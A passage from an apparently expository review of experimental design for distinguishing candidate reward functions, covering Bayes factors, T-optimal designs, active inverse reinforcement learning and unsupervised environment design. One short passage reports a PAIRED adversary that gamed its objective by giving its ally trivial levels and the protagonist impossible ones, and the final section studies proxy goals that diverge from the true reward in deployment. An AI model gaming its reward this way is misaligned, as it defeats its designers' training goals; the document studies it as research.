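An environment can be scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rival hypotheses' predictions, which is the expected log likelihood ratio from one trial when the first hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses give a behavior probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 1.76, and the expected total passes ln 20 (about 3.00) on the second trial. If the probabilities are 90% and 88%, the divergence is 0.002, and reaching the same total takes about 1,500 trials.

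| True helping rate | Rate the rival predicts | Trials for an expected log Bayes factor of ln 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 80 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 89% | 5,700 |

When the difference between two agents' choice probabilities is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to tell them apart. In the two-room example with a discount of 0.9, distinguishing a Company agent (71%) from an Arrival agent (62%) would take about 170 choices.

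These are averages, and a particular run may go worse. In two trials at 90% against 10%, there is an 81% chance that the Bayes factor reaches 81, but an 18% chance that the two results cancel out. After 1,500 trials at 90% against 88%, the evidence still has about a one in ten chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis. It is therefore worth simulating the whole experiment many times to see the spread of outcomes. *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* describes this kind of check, using a simulated task with two options.

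The arithmetic also holds only if trials are independent. A person who has faced the same choice 1,500 times will have learned from it and may be bored. A simulated agent avoids this problem if it starts every trial from the same saved state, but all the trials then share the chance effects of that agent's training, so an experimenter should also train several agents on each reward. With both people and simulated agents, it is usually better to look for an environment with a larger difference than to run more trials.

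### Rivals that can adjust their predictions

In the example, each drive made one fixed prediction. Most hypotheses have adjustable parameters, such as how much approval matters compared with effort, and a rival may be able to match the true model's behaviour if its parameters take the right values. Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975 with a criterion called T-optimality. It treats one model, η₁, as true, lets the rival η₂ choose the parameters θ that imitate it best, and scores the design by the mismatch that remains:

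$$T(\xi)=\min_{\theta}\sum_i w_i\,[\eta_1(x_i)-\eta_2(x_i,\theta)]^2$$

The design ξ is a list of settings xᵢ and the share wᵢ of trials to run at each. The best design maximises T, which for each design is a minimum over the rival's parameters, so finding it is a max-min problem.

Dette and Titoff give an example in which the true curve is 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is any straight line. Measuring only at −1, 0 and 1, as an experimenter might naturally choose to do, scores zero however many times the experimenter repeats the measurements, because the line 1 + 2x meets the curve at all three points.

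The best designs measure only at −1, −½, ½ and 1. One of them puts a sixth of the trials at each end and a third at each of the inner points. The closest line is then 1 + 1.75x, which misses the curve by ¼ at all four points, so the score is 1/16. Dette and Titoff prove that, in general, the highest possible score is the square of the rival's smallest possible worst-case error over the whole range. An experimenter can therefore first find the version of the rival with the smallest worst-case error, then test at points where its error is largest.

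Designs that are good for telling models apart may be poor for other purposes. In this example, another optimal design uses only three of the four points, which is too few to estimate the cubic's four coefficients.

A more serious drawback is that the experimenter has to specify the true model's parameters before the experiment. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, show how much a wrong guess can weaken the design. They compare two curves that pharmacologists use for a response that levels off as the dose rises, only one of which allows a response at zero dose. When they assumed a zero-dose response of −¼ and the real value was −1, the design's score fell below 15% of the best possible over much of the range they examined. An experimenter would need about seven times as many observations to make up for this.

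They propose two remedies. The Bayesian one averages the score over a probability distribution π for the unknown parameters, here called λ. The other, standardised maximin, judges a design by its worst case:

$$V_B(\xi)=\int T(\xi,\lambda)\,\pi(d\lambda)\qquad\qquad V_M(\xi)=\min_{\lambda}\frac{T(\xi,\lambda)}{R(\lambda)}$$

R(λ) is the best score any design could achieve if λ were the true value. Dividing a design's score by R(λ) keeps the worst case from depending entirely on values of λ for which every design does badly. The Bayesian score makes sense when some parameter values are more plausible than others, and the maximin score makes sense when we have little idea which values are plausible.

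The choice matters for the approval hypothesis because imagined approval might lead an approval-driven agent to help even in secret. If A predicts 10% helping when the agent is unwatched, one trial gives 0.53 bits of information about whether the drive is W or A. If A instead predicts anything from 10% to 90%, depending on how strong imagined approval is, and every value is equally likely, the information falls to 0.15 bits. On the worst-case view the score is zero, because A with strong imagined approval behaves exactly like W. A better environment might raise the score, but so would a more specific hypothesis, such as one based on a separate experiment that estimates how strong imagined approval is.

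T-optimality also requires the experimenter to say which model is true. Harman and Müller object that this is what the experiment is supposed to find out, and they propose a criterion that treats the models alike in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* (2020). Another solution is to treat each model in turn as the true one and add up the scores, weighted by how much each comparison matters. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2015) uses such a sum and also averages over unknown parameters. Computing that average requires replacing each probability distribution with a list of sample values, each of which acts as another rival model. This can easily produce more than 200 comparisons. The original 1975 algorithm can fail with more than five, while the algorithm in the 2015 paper handled over 240.

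The squared gap in T-optimality suits measurements with normally distributed errors, but helping or not helping is a yes-or-no result. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Guchenko and Melas, 2015) uses a variant that López-Fidalgo and colleagues introduced in 2007, which replaces the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This score is the average log Bayes factor per trial against the best-fitting version of the rival hypothesis, so we can convert it into a number of trials as before.

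### When the predictions exist only as simulations

All these formulas need the probability of each result under each hypothesis. For an agent that learns by trial and error in a complicated world, nobody can write that probability down. We can only give the agent a reward, let it learn and see what it does.

Hainy and colleagues show that this is enough. For each design under consideration, they simulate data from every model and train a classifier to guess which model produced a given set of data. The classifier's error rate on fresh simulations is the design's score. If a good classifier can't tell the simulated data apart, the design is unlikely to separate the models in a real experiment.

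One test of the method used four models of how an infection spreads among 50 individuals. The designer had to choose when to count the infected. For a single count, the best time was between half and three-quarters of a day after the start. The classifier then chose the wrong model about 56% of the time, compared with 66% for a count on day five and 75% for guessing. Scoring the possible times took less than a minute with the simplest classifier. An older method that matches simulated datasets to one another took more than 18 minutes on four processors.

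More data hardly helped. With two well-timed counts the error rate fell to about 52%, and with five it was still about 51%. An experimenter who knows in advance that even the best schedule will give the wrong answer about half the time can measure something else instead, such as how many people have been exposed but are not yet ill.

The classifier has to be tested on simulations it wasn't trained on. When Hainy and colleagues scored designs on its training data instead, they chose different times for the counts, and with four or five counts those times did about as well as evenly spaced ones.

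Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, estimate the information gain itself. They train a neural network T on pairs, each made up of a hypothesis m and some simulated data y. In some pairs the hypothesis produced the data, and in others the two come from separate simulations. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(m,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{separate}}\!\left[e^{T(m,y)-1}\right]$$

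With enough simulations, this expression never exceeds the true information gain, and it gets closer to it as the network gets better at recognising matched pairs. A search program then tries different designs and keeps the one with the highest estimate. After the real experiment, the same network can quickly compute the probability of each hypothesis as p(m) times e^(T−1).

They applied this to a task in which people repeatedly choose between three options and have to learn each one's fixed probability of paying out. The three rival models gave different accounts of how people balance sticking with a good option against trying the others. Earlier experiments had mostly used moderate probabilities, but the program chose extreme ones. In one block of 30 choices, two options always paid and the third never did. In the other, two options never paid and the third paid 60% of the time.

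These odd-looking settings are informative because they remove competing explanations for a choice. When two options always pay, someone who keeps switching between them isn't doing it for a better payout, so the switching reveals a taste for variety. That taste would be hard to see if payouts were random. Similarly, leaving a helper unwatched and free to leave removes reasons for helping other than the other person's welfare.

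Valentin and colleagues then ran the experiment with 326 people. The optimised settings left less uncertainty than conventional ones about which model described each person. But the two groups also differed in which models fitted them best. A model in which people usually choose the best option so far, but also tend to repeat or avoid their last choice, best fitted 45% of people with the optimised settings and only 14% with conventional settings. With conventional settings, 51% best fitted a model in which people switch between exploring and exploiting. Perhaps people change strategy when payouts are more reliable. If so, greater certainty about a person's model in one environment may not carry over to another, and all three models may be wrong.

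The same approach would work for simulated helpers. An experimenter could train many agents on each candidate reward, put them in a possible test environment and see whether a classifier could tell from their behaviour which reward they were trained on. If only the test environment varies, the same agents can be reused. If the training environment varies too, every candidate design needs new agents, which could take a lot of computation. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination* suggests one way to reduce that computation. It replaces each slow simulation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses a limited number of runs to predict what the simulation would produce at other settings.

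### Choosing each test after seeing the last result

Adaptive design repeats the whole calculation after every result. In *Knowing what to know*, the experimenter starts with probabilities for the models and their parameters, runs the test with the highest expected score, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses them to choose the next test. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* points out that the number of trials need not be fixed, so the experimenter can stop once the evidence is strong enough.

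Myung and Pitt (2009) brought optimal design of this sort to cognitive science, and forgetting became a standard test case. Suppose recall falls as a power of time in one model, 0.9(t + 1)^(−0.5), and exponentially in another, 0.9e^(−0.231t), where t is in seconds. Both models predict 90% recall immediately and 45% after three seconds, so tests at those times can't separate them. After 15 seconds, the first predicts about 23% and the second about 3%. Someone with a better memory would need a longer delay, but the experimenter doesn't know how good a person's memory is until testing has begun, so it helps to adjust the delay during the experiment.

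*Adaptive Design Optimization* (Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, 2010) used mutual information to choose the tests in this way. *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People* (Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, 2009) had already used adaptive design with volunteers to compare power, exponential and hyperbolic models of forgetting.

Always choosing the test that gives the most information right away can be a mistake, because some tests are useful only in combination. Suppose each person has one of two equally likely drives, W or A. When watched, half of the people with each drive help 80% of the time and half help 40%. When nobody is watching, people with drive W help at the same rate as before, and people with drive A help half as often. Suppose also that we can measure helping rates exactly.

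Observing people only in public gives no information about their drive. Observing them only in secret gives half a bit, because a rate of 80% points to W and a rate of 20% to A, but a rate of 40% could mean either an unhelpful W or a helpful A. Observing them in both settings always identifies the drive. The public test serves as a control condition, but a score that counts only the information from the next test gives it no value.

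Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, offer a score that does value it. Their method, equivalence class edge cutting, lists every variant of every hypothesis, here helpful W, unhelpful W, helpful A and unhelpful A. It draws a line, called an edge, between every two variants with different drives and weights it by the product of their probabilities. A test result cuts an edge if it rules out either of its variants. The method then chooses the test expected to cut the most weight for the resources it uses.

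The example has four lines. The public test always cuts three of them, and the secret test cuts three and a half on average, so the method starts with the secret test and goes on to the public one if the rate turns out to be 40%. Information gain gives the same order in this small case, but only this method gives the public test credit from the start.

Golovin and colleagues prove that the method's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely variant. With a thousand equally likely variants, this is about 15 times the best possible cost. The guarantee is loose, but the usual alternatives can do far worse. One popular method picks the test that should eliminate the most variants, whether or not they have different drives. It can take an average of n/2 tests for n variants, even when a single test would identify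 the drive. In some cases, the cost of greedy information gain relative to that of the best strategy grows almost in proportion to n.

The proof is simplest when each variant predicts every result with certainty. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that when results are noisy, some chance of error remains even after every available test. Golovin and colleagues therefore aim for the conclusion the experimenter would have reached by running all the tests. In practice, they use a faster approximation of the method.

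Golovin and colleagues tried that approximation on four economic theories of how people choose between gambles. In simulations with noisy choices and known parameters, it identified the right theory more often than information gain did. Three other common methods did worse than picking questions at random. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did slightly better. They then gave 11 people 30 questions each, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The theory that people maximise their average winnings best fitted seven people's choices, prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains, best fitted two people's, and the other two theories best fitted one person's each. They say that this took fewer questions than earlier experiments, but they didn't give comparable people a fixed list of questions, so it is unclear how many fewer questions their method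 needs.

A 2018 study, described in *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, gives more direct evidence that calculation beats intuition. Balietti and colleagues asked experts in economics and behavioural science to choose two settings of an economic game so that rival models would disagree as much as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than the computed one. There is little to gain from computing a design if the data are noisy in every design, or if a hand-made design already separates the models almost perfectly.

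Adaptive testing of people has a further risk. Valentin and colleagues, who fixed their settings in advance, warn that participants may notice an experiment adapting to them and change their behaviour. This would be a particular problem in a test of approval, because a participant who notices witnesses and exits repeatedly appearing and disappearing may conclude that someone is studying how kind they are, and then feel watched even when alone.

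## How are environments chosen when the reward must be inferred from behaviour?

The designs so far choose between a few reward hypotheses already written down. Often an observer has only a list of things that might matter to an agent, and wants to find out how much each one matters. Active reward learning uses the same loop as adaptive design, but after each result the observer updates probabilities over every reward function under consideration.

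Updating requires a model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Most researchers use the softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

$$\pi_R(a|s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

Q*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

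Suppose a stranger drops her shopping in an empty street. An agent that cares about her welfare gets 1 more unit of reward from helping than from walking on, and an agent that cares only about approval gets 1 less. If β is 2, the welfare-driven agent helps 88% of the time and the approval-driven agent 12%, so seeing an agent help once multiplies the odds that it is welfare-driven by 7.4. If β is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, and the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

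Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to every step of every demonstration. If the agent produces demonstration τᵢ in environment θᵢ, the probability of a reward function R given all the data D is

$$P(R|D)\propto P(R)\prod_i\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{R,\theta_i}(a|s)$$

Combining demonstrations from different environments only requires multiplying their likelihoods, because the agent has the same reward in all of them. The resulting distribution over reward functions is hard to compute. It usually has no formula, so programs draw samples from it instead, and older methods have to work out the best policy again for each reward function they try.

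### Three kinds of query

An observer who can't alter the environment can still choose where the demonstrator starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid that contains a goal and patches of mud, water and lava. The observer knows where everything is but not how much the demonstrator dislikes each kind of ground. The demonstrator's route reveals very little if it starts beside the goal, but if it starts where the shortest route crosses mud, the observer learns whether it would rather go round.

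Most earlier methods of this type had the demonstrator say what it would do in individual states. Bajgar and colleagues prefer whole trajectories, since it is more natural for a person to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots.

Another kind of query asks a person which of two trajectories is better. The usual model of the answer, due to Bradley and Terry, is a softmax over the two returns. The person doesn't have to be able to perform the task, but each answer provides at most one bit, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. A worse drawback for studying the motives behind helping is that the person answers in front of the experimenter, so someone who craves approval has a reason to say that they would rather help in secret.

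The most powerful query is a whole environment, in which the observer changes what the agent's actions lead to. Moving the starting point doesn't change those consequences, so it can't remove ambiguities that only a change in dynamics or discount resolves. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an early method for choosing environments, by He and Dragan in 2021. A designer writes a rough reward function, the program looks for an unusual environment in which that reward leads to bad behaviour, and the designer revises the reward after seeing the failure. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead infer the reward from what a demonstrator does in each environment.

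### Choosing mazes by regret

Their 2024 method, Environment Design for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning (ED-BIRL), looks for the environment in which the observer's current beliefs about the reward would be the worst guide to action. It scores an environment by its Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the reward functions that the observer still thinks possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P(R|D)}\left[G^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

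Here G is the regret defined earlier. The minimum is over policies, because the observer would choose the policy that hedges best. The maximum picks the environment where even the best hedge loses a lot. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current posterior.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over that sample, and record the regret.
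3. Put the demonstrator in the environment with the highest recorded regret.
4. Add the new demonstration to the data and update the posterior.

The second step only requires finding the best policy for the average of the sampled rewards. That policy has the lowest average regret because a policy's return is linear in the reward.

Suppose an observer has watched an agent walk to square A and thinks there is an even chance that square B is also a goal. In the original maze A is much nearer, so going to A is best either way and the maze scores zero. The observer could move the walls so that the agent can reach B on its third move or A on its eleventh, but not both. With a discount of 0.9, A is then worth 0.35, and B is worth 0.81 if it is a goal. Going to B loses 0.35 if B isn't a goal, which is an average regret of 0.17. Going to A loses 0.46 if B is a goal, which is an average regret of 0.23.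 The new maze's score is the lower of the two averages, 0.17, and the direction the agent takes there will be good evidence about whether B is a goal.

A maze with every goal walled off scores zero, because all policies do equally badly in it. The zero score is useful because an observer who looked only for unfamiliar environments might choose one where the demonstrator can't do anything.

The experiment used a grid with three goals worth 1 each and lava squares worth −1 each. The program could move obstacles but not goals or lava, and it received two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it chose itself, the program had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. When the maze stayed fixed for the same number of rounds, the program found only the nearest goal, in the top right corner.

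Random mazes did little better. Each square had a 30% chance of getting an obstacle, and some mazes shut the demonstrator in completely. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried eight random mazes that left a way out, but the program still didn't find all three goals, because a random wall rarely blocks the one route that has to be blocked.

Sampling a full posterior is too slow for simulated robots, so a second version of the method, ED-AIRL, estimates one reward function from each environment's demonstrations and treats those estimates as equally likely. It then fits a single reward to all the demonstrations together and picks the environment where that reward would do worst according to the separate estimates. The table shows how well policies trained on the inferred rewards performed in ten environments that were not used for demonstrations. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator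 scores 100. Every method had 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing environments by regret beat watching the demonstrator in a single environment on all four tasks. But random choice did about as well as regret on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the differences between the two are well within the margin of error. The environments in those tasks differed in things like gravity and the robot's body, and apparently almost any variety was enough. Choosing by regret did better than random choice in the continuous maze, where the program learned to avoid environments that were nearly the same as the original and one in which the agent couldn't move at all.

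In the Swimmer test, a program that copied the demonstrator's actions without inferring any reward scored 130. Good performance in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

The method is also slow. The number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine. This might be acceptable with simulated helpers, but it is too long for a person to wait for the next room.

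### Later methods for choosing environments

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee of how quickly their method learns. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide one for a somewhat random demonstrator whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they calculate how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if one of the weights changed slightly. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate that weight if the behaviour would change a lot, but no number of demonstrations in that environment will help if it wouldn't change at all.

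This sensitivity depends on the weights, which the observer doesn't know yet, so Villin and colleagues begin with a warm-up in which the demonstrator visits every available environment in turn. Once the estimate of the weights is reliable, the program chooses the environment that offers the most information relative to what it has already collected. The researchers prove that after n rounds the loss from relying on the inferred reward, even in the worst available environment, falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method learned an equally useful reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that rival methods, including the 2024 approach, needed.

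The warm-up would matter in a study of why someone helps others. If the first few observations happened to suggest that the person helps to win approval, the experimenter might then vary only the audience and never find out that the person also helps less when it is easy to leave.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses an environment and a pair of trajectories together. It samples several reward functions from its current probability distribution over rewards, picks a varied subset and works out the best trajectory for each in a proposed environment. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison should provide the most information about the reward. An outer search adjusts the environment to maximise this expected information. In one task, a delivery robot crosses different kinds of terrain, and the program can turn grass into gravel if that would make the candidate rewards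 favour different routes. In simulations and a user study, *CRED* learned people's rewards more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods.

This is close to a general method for designing environments that discriminate between reward hypotheses. An experimenter could sample one agent that is mostly sympathetic and one that mostly wants approval, compute what each would do in a proposed room, and rearrange the room until they behave differently. Computing each agent's behaviour is feasible for a robot's route but much harder for a social situation.

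### Regret or information about the reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues see it as an advantage that regret does not depend on any part of the reward that no good policy would act on, since learning about that part would waste demonstrations. This makes sense for someone building a robot that has to perform well, but someone who wants to know which drive a person has may need the differences that regret does not capture.

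Suppose again that an agent is equally likely to care about welfare or about approval, and let β be 1. In an emergency in front of a crowd, the welfare-driven agent values helping 1 more than not helping, and the approval-driven agent values it 3 more. In private, the welfare-driven agent values doing a small favour 0.2 more than doing nothing, and the approval-driven agent values it 0.2 less.

| Situation | Welfare-driven agent helps | Approval-driven agent helps | Bayesian regret | Expected information |
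|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency before a crowd | 73% | 95% | 0 | 0.07 bits |
| Small favour in private | 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 0.007 bits |

Helping is best for both agents in the emergency, so an observer who wants only to act well has nothing useful to learn there. ED-BIRL would choose the small favour, even though the emergency provides ten times as much information about the drive. If the emergency were the only available situation, the Bayesian regret would be zero from the start, so there would be no reason to collect data and the odds would stay even.

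The emergency is informative only if the observer knows β, since a welfare-driven agent with a β of 3 would also help 95% of the time. The small favour is informative at any positive β, because the welfare-driven agent helps more than half the time and the approval-driven agent less than half. An experimenter should therefore choose a situation where the drives favour opposite actions and a lot is at stake, and rely on differences in how strongly they favour the same action only when β is well known.

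The two scores also conflict less in Villin and colleagues' framework, because it counts the demonstrator's randomness as part of the best policy. Two rewards that favour the same action to different degrees therefore have different best policies, so confusing them causes a loss above zero.

Bajgar and colleagues give each aim its own score. Reward-EIG suits an observer who cares about the reward itself, such as a researcher studying what motivates mice in a maze. It is the expected information gain, or mutual information, between the demonstration τ and the reward R. PAC-EIG suits an observer who wants a reliable apprentice, meaning a policy that performs well under the demonstrator's reward:

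$$\text{Reward-EIG}(s_0)=I(\tau;R\,|\,s_0,D)\qquad\quad\text{PAC-EIG}(s_0)=I(\tau;E\,|\,s_0,D)$$

For each state, the variable E compares the apprentice's planned action with every alternative and records only whether it is at least as good, slightly worse or significantly worse. Once the observer knows that stepping in lava is worse than going round it, E is known in that state. Finding out exactly how bad lava is then adds to the Reward-EIG score but not to the PAC-EIG score.

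A policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its return is within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average number of demonstrations needed to reach this standard, the first such guarantee for active learning from demonstrators who make mistakes. The limit is very loose. For a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, a discount of 0.9, a β of 4 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it is more than a trillion demonstrations. In a random grid of that size, about 50 were enough to meet the standard with a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often.

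In that grid, the agent could start from only two squares, and Reward-EIG did clearly worse at producing a good apprentice. In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two scores did about equally well on both aims, probably because almost every square's reward affects performance when the agent might start beside it. The choice between the scores therefore matters most when good performance depends on only a small part of the reward.

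Neither score is quite right for telling rival drives apart. Reward-EIG counts information about any part of the reward, including how much the person dislikes effort, while PAC-EIG counts only information about how to act. But an experimenter can aim information gain at whatever feature of the reward matters by changing what E records. If E recorded only whether sympathy or approval has the larger weight, the same calculation would favour situations that settle that question.

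### Uncertainty that no query can reduce

Information gain also avoids some failures of simpler rules. One earlier method places the demonstrator wherever its actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" in one corner, from which the agent can't escape. No action there is better than any other, so the demonstrator chooses at random and remains unpredictable. The method chose the jail every time, and the demonstrations revealed nothing about the reward, while both of their scores led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. The earlier method would fail in the same way with someone who tosses a coin between two equally kind ways of helping. Information gain subtracts the randomness that would remain even if the observer knew the reward, so it gives the jail a score of zero.

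Lopes and colleagues, who introduced active inverse reinforcement learning in 2009, used a different rule, based on how uncertain the observer is about the demonstrator's action probabilities. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state is worth 1 and the other is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability. In the second state, each of two actions is worth 2 or 3, and the observer doesn't know which is better. The rule picks the first state, although the observer already knows the best action there.

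Bajgar and colleagues present this as a failure for someone training an apprentice, but it would be no better for a scientist. With a β of 2, and if the choice affects nothing else, the demonstrator would pick the worse action about once in 3,000 choices if the better one is worth 5, and about once in 160,000 if it is worth 7. Both rates are so low that an observer could be very unsure which is right and still have no practical way to find out. One observation in this state provides about 0.00015 bits about the reward, compared with 0.085 bits in the other state.

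Another method, by Brown and colleagues, starts the demonstrator wherever the apprentice risks the largest loss. That loss may come from a decision much later in the trajectory, in which case a demonstration starting at that decision would be more useful.

### How many queries does careful choice save?

All these methods depend on an accurate estimate of the observer's uncertainty, which until recently was available only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, QVIRL. Finding the best policy for a given reward is slow, but calculating a reward from Q-values is quick, because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. QVIRL therefore trains a neural network to estimate a probability distribution over Q-values and converts that into a distribution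 over rewards.

In 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. When both used Reward-EIG to choose demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched a slow sampling method used as the reference, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. An overconfident method underestimates how much it can still learn, so it chooses poor queries and does not correct its errors. Choosing queries with QVIRL also worked much better than choosing them at random in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing that is too complex for the sampling method.

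Zhou and Biyik address the same problem for comparisons between trajectories. They represent the reward with a neural network, which has too many parameters to compute its uncertainty exactly. They therefore track uncertainty along only 200 directions in the parameter space, chosen from the path the parameters took during a short initial training run. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as the common approach of training several networks.

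In a comparison of three rules for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods of tracking uncertainty. The other two rules, one based on disagreement between sampled models and the other on how unpredictable the answer is, sometimes did worse than random questions.

When Zhou and Biyik used answers collected from many different people, none of the methods predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the people, since their method assumes a single set of preferences. An experimenter who pools the choices of sympathetic and approval-seeking helpers would have a similar problem, and might infer a mixture of the two drives that no individual helper has.

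Information gain can also fail. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study how to tune a wearable robot to its user. The user tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one, while sensors measure outcomes such as effort. The program has to learn what each setting does to this user's body while also learning how much the user cares about each outcome. With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, they counted the comparisons the program needed to predict preferences with 10% error.

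| How the program chose settings | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By mutual information | 563 |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 |

Selecting by mutual information saved about 40% of the comparisons. But Park and Collins found that the saving disappeared as the number of outcomes grew. With the largest number they tested, selecting by mutual information took more comparisons than random choice. Their explanation is that a large space always has regions with hardly any data, where the candidate rewards disagree only because each extrapolates differently. Selecting by mutual information favours those regions, although settling the disagreement there may not help elsewhere.

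Boundary lookahead, the proposed method, instead estimates how much trying a setting would reduce uncertainty across a whole set of unresolved comparisons. It kept its advantage at every size tested. At two minutes per comparison, it would save a user about 18 hours compared with random choice, though its 413 comparisons would still take nearly 14 hours. Most of that time goes into telling apart outcomes that the user values almost equally. About 50 comparisons were enough for outcomes with a moderate or large difference in value.

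These figures come entirely from simulated users, whose preferences stay fixed and who never get bored. Still, they support testing a few well-defined drives rather than trying to learn everything a person might value. The choice of drives then matters, because Park and Collins found that leaving out an outcome the user cared about sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. If a wish to be understood might plausibly explain why someone helps, it is safer to include it alongside sympathy and approval and see whether the data rule it out.

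## How can an algorithm search for environments in which candidate drives disagree?

A maze of 13 by 13 squares has more than 10⁵⁰ possible wall layouts, even before counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese, which is too many to score. If only a few layouts separate two candidate drives, an experimenter who draws mazes by hand or at random may never find one. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in which an algorithm searches for environments.

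Researchers developed these methods to train agents, not to test hypotheses. A program called the adversary creates levels by setting an environment's free parameters, such as the positions of walls. An agent trains in these levels, and the adversary uses the agent's results to choose the next levels.

The adversary needs a rule for choosing levels. Picking the levels where the agent earns the least reward favors levels that nobody could solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this rule in a maze, and agents trained this way did badly everywhere. The cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of the random levels it started from.

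Regret is zero both in a maze where the cheese is walled off and in one the agent has already mastered. An adversary that searches for high regret therefore selects levels where the agent could do better.

### From PAIRED to edited levels

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each level, which the adversary usually doesn't know. Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret using two agents: the protagonist, which they want to train, and the antagonist, which is allied with the adversary. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it gains nothing from a level that neither agent can solve.

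This arrangement can fail if the adversary learns to tell the two agents apart. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an adversary that did this and gave its ally trivial tasks and the protagonist impossible ones.

Later methods mostly dropped the trained level generator. Prioritised level replay, which *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected to the theory behind PAIRED, generates levels at random and stores the most promising ones for reuse. In the robust version, the agent trains only on stored levels, and the random ones serve only as candidates for the store. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that a stored level's chance of reuse depends on its estimated regret and on how old the estimate is, since a level that was hard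 for the agent may have become easy.

Random generation rarely produces a useful level when there are many parameters. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), therefore also makes small random edits, such as adding a wall, to levels that have scored well, and keeps the edited versions that score well.

### Can a search for regret find the telling mazes?

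Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied these methods to a problem much closer to telling drives apart. They asked whether an adversary given no information about a proxy goal would still find the levels where pursuing the proxy and the true goal lead to different behavior.

In their theory, a level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true reward. Suppose a share α of training levels are C-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and the share rises to β after training. Suppose also that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return.

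The first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, Λ_train. If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere and satisfies both of these:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

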